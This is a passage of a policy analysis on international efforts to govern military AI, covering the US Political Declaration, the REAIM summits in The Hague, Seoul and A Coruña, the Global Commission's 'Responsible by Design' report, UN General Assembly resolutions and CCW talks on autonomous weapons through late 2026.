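The declaration is more specific than the Call to Action. It names humanitarian law and weapons, which the Call does not, and it gives defence ministries tasks they can assign to lawyers, engineers and senior officials. The endorsing states also promise that they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do it. Kahn (2024) makes a similar comparison in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, judging that the Call mainly asks states to acknowledge the subject's importance. But the Call is more detailed on handling data, and neither document sets a minimum time for the officer's review.

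### Who endorsed it, and the Bletchley summit

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Some reports gave 31 because they left out the United States. *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* (Fox Business) reported that 45 governments had joined the United States by 13 November, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gave a total of 47 later that month. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024. The latest firm total is 54, reached by the first plenary meeting in March, though a few states may have joined afterwards.

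More than half of the endorsers were European. The declaration also attracted some governments that had not endorsed the Call to Action, including Hungary, Iceland, Liberia and Malawi (U.S. State Department, 2023). Norway had endorsed the Call but had not joined the declaration by March 2024, as Depp noted. China had also endorsed the Call but did not join the declaration.

Harris made her announcement on the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Kahn points out that the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement on AI safety, applied only to commercial AI. China endorsed it but not the American text on military AI. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that China and Russia may have objected more to who wrote the military declaration than to its content. This is speculation, but China's endorsement of the Call makes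 it believable in China's case.

The Biden administration deliberately kept military and civilian AI separate. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe AI for sustainable development without a vote. A senior official told reporters that leaving out military uses had been "a purposeful choice" in seeking consensus, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The separation made agreement on civilian AI easier, but it does not match how the technology is used, because armed forces increasingly use the same commercial models as everyone else.

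### The plenary and its working groups

The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries on 19 and 20 March 2024, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Forty-six of the 54 endorsing states attended, along with 14 observers that had not endorsed the text. Unlike the REAIM summits, the meeting was for governments only and held behind closed doors. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, argued that this let officials discuss their difficulties.

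The participants set up three working groups to put the measures into practice. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, auditable documents and appropriate care. Austria, at first without a co-leader, led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias. A month later, Austria hosted the Vienna conference in support of a treaty on autonomous weapons, so at least one government saw no conflict between the declaration and a treaty.

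Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of its online Responsible AI Toolkit, showed delegates how it worked and answered questions. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States did not want to impose its standards and could learn from others, including Ukraine. The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025.

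### How the process stopped

The process ended when the US administration changed in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, the US government still urged states to adopt "measures for the responsible development, deployment, and use of AI" and called its own approach the "gold standard". But it voted against a UN resolution on the subject that October, and in February 2026 it declined to endorse the outcome of the REAIM summit in A Coruña.

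The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, gave the clearest statement of the new policy on 9 January 2026, in a six-page AI strategy memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He wanted the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to remove obstacles.

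The term "responsible AI" appears only in a heading, followed by "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under it, Hegseth rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers could not prohibit military uses that the law allows. The law of war still applies under this policy, but the declaration was supposed to add good practice beyond what the law requires. A 30-day deadline for general-purpose models is also hard to reconcile with the declaration's measures on defined uses and rigorous testing.

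Hegseth did not mention the declaration or Directive 3000.09. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that he had not explicitly rescinded the earlier policy on human control, but warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. Defense One called that policy "meaningful human control", but the directive's standard is the looser "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hegseth did order officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, which could still weaken the directive in practice.

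The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the declaration. The text has no withdrawal procedure, and a government doesn't need one to stop acting on a political promise. The United States therefore seems to remain an endorser of a text it no longer promotes.

### The states that stayed out

Critics' main complaint is that the states that most worried the declaration's supporters did not join it. China and Russia stayed out, and Depp noted that India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined by March 2024 either, which left most of the world's nuclear-armed states outside. He warned that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association raised the more basic objection that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity".

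Kahn defended the declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that reduces the risk of war by making each side's conduct easier to understand. She compared it with Cold War measures such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison also shows the declaration's weakness, which is that it mostly connected the United States with friendly countries rather than rivals.

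The better defence of the Declaration is that it spread practical methods. An endorser's badly tested system can kill civilians or start a crisis whether or not China has signed anything, and allies that fight together need to trust each other's systems. Smaller armed forces could also learn from the Pentagon's decade of experience instead of working everything out themselves. Johnson reported "incredibly positive feedback" on the toolkit, but he was describing his own work days after the meeting, and neither he nor the other officials named a country that had changed how it tested or bought AI. The working groups then had only about ten months before the administration changed.

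The case for the declaration rests on a plausible mechanism that had little time to work. The critics were right that US rivals were missing, but they paid less attention to how much the process depended on the US government, which supplied the text and much of the expertise and hosted the first meeting. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn proposed in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM summits, led by middle powers, take over some of the declaration's training and support for other countries.

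## The Global Commission, the later summits and the move to the United Nations

The Dutch government announced the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the Hague summit, although the Call to Action does not mention it. The Commission published its report in September 2025. By then South Korea had hosted a second summit, and the Dutch and South Korean governments had brought the issue of military AI to the UN General Assembly.

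### The Commission and its members

The Commission's job was to connect the many groups working on military AI and to give states, armed forces and companies concrete recommendations. The Dutch foreign ministry asked the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies to run the secretariat, according to HCSS (2026). Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, became chair only in early 2024, and the Commission began meeting that July.

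GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists 17 commissioners besides Yun, and 31 expert advisers. Two of the 2023 sceptics took part, Stuart Russell as a commissioner and Jessica Dorsey as an adviser. The commissioners also included Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official.

In 2025, the Commission twice collected outside comments on its work. It thanks people from the ICRC and SIPRI, and ministries of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain, which have all hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit. No American or Chinese ministry is on the list, so there is no record of comments from the two governments whose support the hosts had most wanted in The Hague.

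### "Responsible by Design"

The title refers to building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start of development, and into the army that will use it, instead of checking for it at the end. The Commission derives three principles from this. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. Developers must follow a structured process of design and testing throughout a system's life, so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Institutions must give the people involved the training and tools to make informed decisions.

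The second principle could be hard on the officer who approves 200 targets a day, because it places final responsibility on the operator. Elsewhere the Commission spreads responsibility across commanders, states and developers, and the third principle requires the army to put the officer in a position to decide properly. An army that adopted only the second principle could blame the officer for bad decisions without having to meet that requirement.

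The Commission then makes five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and existing international law, and translate these into detailed guidance that identifies unlawful uses.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility from a system's conception to its retirement, backed by training and rigorous testing.
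4. Set up a permanent dialogue among states, armed forces, industry and civil society, starting from a yearly REAIM meeting and perhaps moving into the UN later.
5. Create a central network of experts to help states that have less knowledge of the subject.

The Commission calls for something legally binding only in its nuclear recommendation, and it weakens this in the explanation by accepting "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A policy declaration is weaker because a later government can usually reverse it. For military AI as a whole, the Commission lets states choose between working towards a framework convention and writing a non-binding text with a way of measuring progress, modelled on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The second option resembles the national roadmaps that Teeratanabodee had proposed in 2023.

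The Commission explains much more fully than the Call to Action how decision-support systems can mislead people. Besides automation bias, it describes anchoring, where a machine's first estimate of civilian deaths influences a commander's later judgement even after new data contradicts it. It also warns that commanders who rely on software for such estimates may lose the ability to make them unaided. It finds "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, although governments often cite the protection of civilians as a reason to adopt the technology.

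South Korea launched the report at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. The Commission hoped the third summit would move on from the Blueprint for Action, the Seoul summit's outcome text, to a "Plan for Action".

### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. The organisers held regional consultations beforehand, and Kenya convened the African round. These consultations partly answered the complaint that Western voices had dominated in The Hague. The Dutch defence minister said the first summit had been about "creating shared understanding" and that states were now moving towards action, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

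The resulting Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has 20 points: six on international peace and security, six on putting responsible AI into practice and eight on future governance. By the Commission's count, 63 states endorsed it. The Blueprint fills several gaps in the Call to Action. It names international humanitarian law and identifies AI-enabled weapons and combat decision-support systems as uses that may need particular attention. Under point 9, responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and armed forces need to keep humans appropriately involved, including through measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force".

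The word "appropriate" again lets each government choose its own standard. Point 12 also says that work on responsible AI does not hamper research and innovation, a reassurance to defence ministries. South Korean officials acknowledged that much of the Blueprint overlapped with earlier texts, including the US Political Declaration.

China, which had endorsed the Call, did not endorse the Blueprint. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* says China's reasons were "likely" strategic but does not name them. India and Israel attended but did not endorse it either. The hosts again excluded Russia.

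The nuclear clause is one possible cause. Point 5 of the final text calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. This closely follows the clause that negotiators had removed from the US declaration a year earlier. In November 2024, two months after Seoul, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China probably did not object to the principle itself. It may have objected to the clause's scope, which covers the early-warning and intelligence systems that "inform" a nuclear decision as well as the launch order.

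The nuclear clause also cannot explain why China did not endorse the 2026 text, which has no such clause. China's stated preference for the UN as the main channel fits both refusals better, although China held the same preference in 2023 and still endorsed the Call.

### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain postponed the third summit from September 2025 to 4 and 5 February 2026. The summit aimed to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to *Summit 2026* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eighty-five states attended, and 35 had endorsed the outcome text, the Pathways to Action, when the summit closed. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 by 26 February, and Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, gave 45 in July. Neither the United States nor China was among the endorsers.

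| | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 paragraphs | 20 points | 28 paragraphs |
| Endorsers | 57 on the official list, 58 by the Commission's count | 63 | 45 by July 2026 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Humanitarian law | Not named | Named | Named |
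| Weapons | Not named | Named | Named |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Absent | Point 5 | Absent |

Of the three texts, the Pathways has the fewest endorsers and is the most practical. It invites states to test systems for defined uses, conduct legal reviews of weapons, keep audit trails, report incidents and name a responsible official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. It also warns, in paragraph 11, that rapid advances, possibly including artificial superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe.

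Paragraph 12 comes closest to addressing the officer's problem. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should take account of the context and the officer's training and fatigue. An investigator could use the audit trail to show how long the officer had spent on each target. But the Pathways still set no minimum, and many of the paragraphs begin with verbs such as "consider" or "encourage".

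RSIS found only two of the Commission's five core recommendations in the text, the ones on law and ethics and on national policies. It attributed the omission of the nuclear recommendation to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals, and the omission of the permanent dialogue and the expert network to their cost. The count is right on a strict reading, but a little harsh. Paragraph 24 promotes regional centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs, which would do some of the network's work, and paragraph 28 presupposes further summits.

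Five commissioners nevertheless presented the report in plenary in A Coruña. The day before the summit, HCSS ran a workshop on a management chart that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a project. For a targeting system, such a chart would have to name both the officer who reviews the targets and the person who decided that the officer could review 200 a day.

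The Pathways also list confidence-building measures. States could share their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and set up crisis communications. The Commission's model for such measures is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of naval accidents. The Commission argues that the agreement worked because it addressed a single way that an unwanted war could start. The measures in the Pathways are much less specific. Unless the United States and China took part, the measures would also mainly connect states already on good terms, as the US declaration did.

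### Why fewer states endorsed the third text

Timing accounts for part of the fall. Ten more states joined between February and July, raising the total from 35 to 45, but that is still well below the 63 of Seoul and the 57 or 58 of The Hague. RSIS argues that the process lost momentum because of the postponement. It also points to worsening US relations with China and with Europe, the latter strained by disputes over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. The change in US policy explains why the United States did not join, but not why so many other states at the summit held back.

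Some observers think the General Assembly had begun to draw states away from the summits. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship shows that the founders saw no rivalry, but it leaves open how a small foreign ministry with few diplomats to spare would choose between the two. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credited the summits with building momentum but described REAIM as "at an inflection point" as UN processes grew.

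The content of the Pathways may also have discouraged some governments from endorsing them. A government that had endorsed general principles might hesitate over audit trails and incident reports, which its critics could ask to see. No source documents a government refusing for this reason, and the mild wording of the Pathways makes the objection weak, but it would fit a pattern in which support shrank as the requests became more detailed.

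### Military AI at the General Assembly

The first Dutch and South Korean resolution, Resolution 79/239, passed on 24 December 2024 with 159 votes in favour. It asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which kept the subject separate from the CCW talks. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, count 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A year earlier, 73 states had responded to a similar request about autonomous weapons, and Bruun et al. infer that governments have more developed positions on that subject.

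In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on states' views of military AI. States hoped it would bring greater speed and accuracy, but worried about shorter times for targeting decisions, loss of human control and unintended escalation. Some thought initiatives outside the UN, including REAIM, risked fragmenting the discussion. Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, encouraged regional confidence-building measures, and recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

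Resolution 80/58 followed on 1 December 2025, with 167 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither voted against it nor abstained, although it abstained the same day on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons.

The resolution received 167 votes in New York, compared with 45 endorsements of the Pathways, but voting for it committed a state to less. Its main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which a state could support without promising to change anything in its own army. The General Assembly also made no more progress on nuclear weapons than the summits had. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, according to RSIS. The five permanent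 members of the Security Council had all made some commitment to human control, but they seem unwilling to let other states write the terms.

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. Bruun and colleagues had expected that meeting in Geneva would bring in the expertise built up over a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the discussions as a new forum for global rules on military AI. The agenda ran from basic terminology to next diplomatic steps, but Harjani judged that neither the exchanges nor the Secretary-General's report had yet identified specific areas of consensus.

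Companies have no seat of their own in the General Assembly, and UNIDIR has done much of the work of bringing them into these debates. In 2024 it founded a roundtable on AI, security and ethics in partnership with Microsoft, which held its first global conference in Geneva a year later. In A Coruña, UNIDIR met privately with company representatives to discuss misuse and gaps in safety checks.

The third resolution goes further by providing for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted it on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). This is the closest states have come to the permanent dialogue that the Commission recommended and the dedicated process that Guterres wanted, though the dialogue does not commit them to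 negotiating rules.

### Autonomous weapons and the great powers

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons reached their own deadline in 2026. Since 2024 the expert group had worked through a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept updating. Support had grown for banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with humanitarian law and restricting all others. Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". But Austria and Pakistan thought existing law already required such control, while the United States saw it only as useful guidance on how to comply with the law. The difference matters because a state that ignores guidance, unlike one that breaks a legal requirement, may not have acted unlawfully.

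In September 2026, US and Russian diplomats reportedly spent the last 15 hours of the session rewriting the draft and deleted wording that would have required AI weapons to be "predictable and reliable". *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) relays this from a report that cites anonymous sources. If the report is accurate, the two governments removed a requirement that most armies would want for their own soldiers' safety.

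The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November. States agreed to two more years of talks and to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement, weakened by opposition from the United States and Russia, left open whether the rules would be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the result more hopefully, as a path towards an international agreement.

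Both descriptions are fair, because after a decade of discussion states now have a task and a deadline, but any one of them can still block the result. The campaign for a treaty had broad support by then. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is Stop Killer Robots' count from halfway through the conference.

The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would be much broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks contained it. The agreement would also need much more detail before it constrained either army, because "involved" could describe an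 officer who presses a button every few seconds.

### A fourth summit in Nairobi

When the A Coruña summit closed, no country had offered to host another. Kenya came forward on 19 June 2026, two days after the Geneva exchanges, and will hold the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said it would focus on "practical implementation", including training and preparing institutions (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*).

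Harjani thinks Kenya should not make another outcome document the main goal. He suggests working groups to write guidelines on particular problems, an idea he takes from the stalled US declaration. He also suggests a permanent forum for companies and more help for states through regional organisations. He thinks REAIM could take up technical questions that the General Assembly is badly suited to settle, such as how to test military AI and how it affects commanders' decisions. The working groups are a sensible idea, since one on decision-support systems could at least propose how long an officer needs to review a target, which none of the three summit texts has done.
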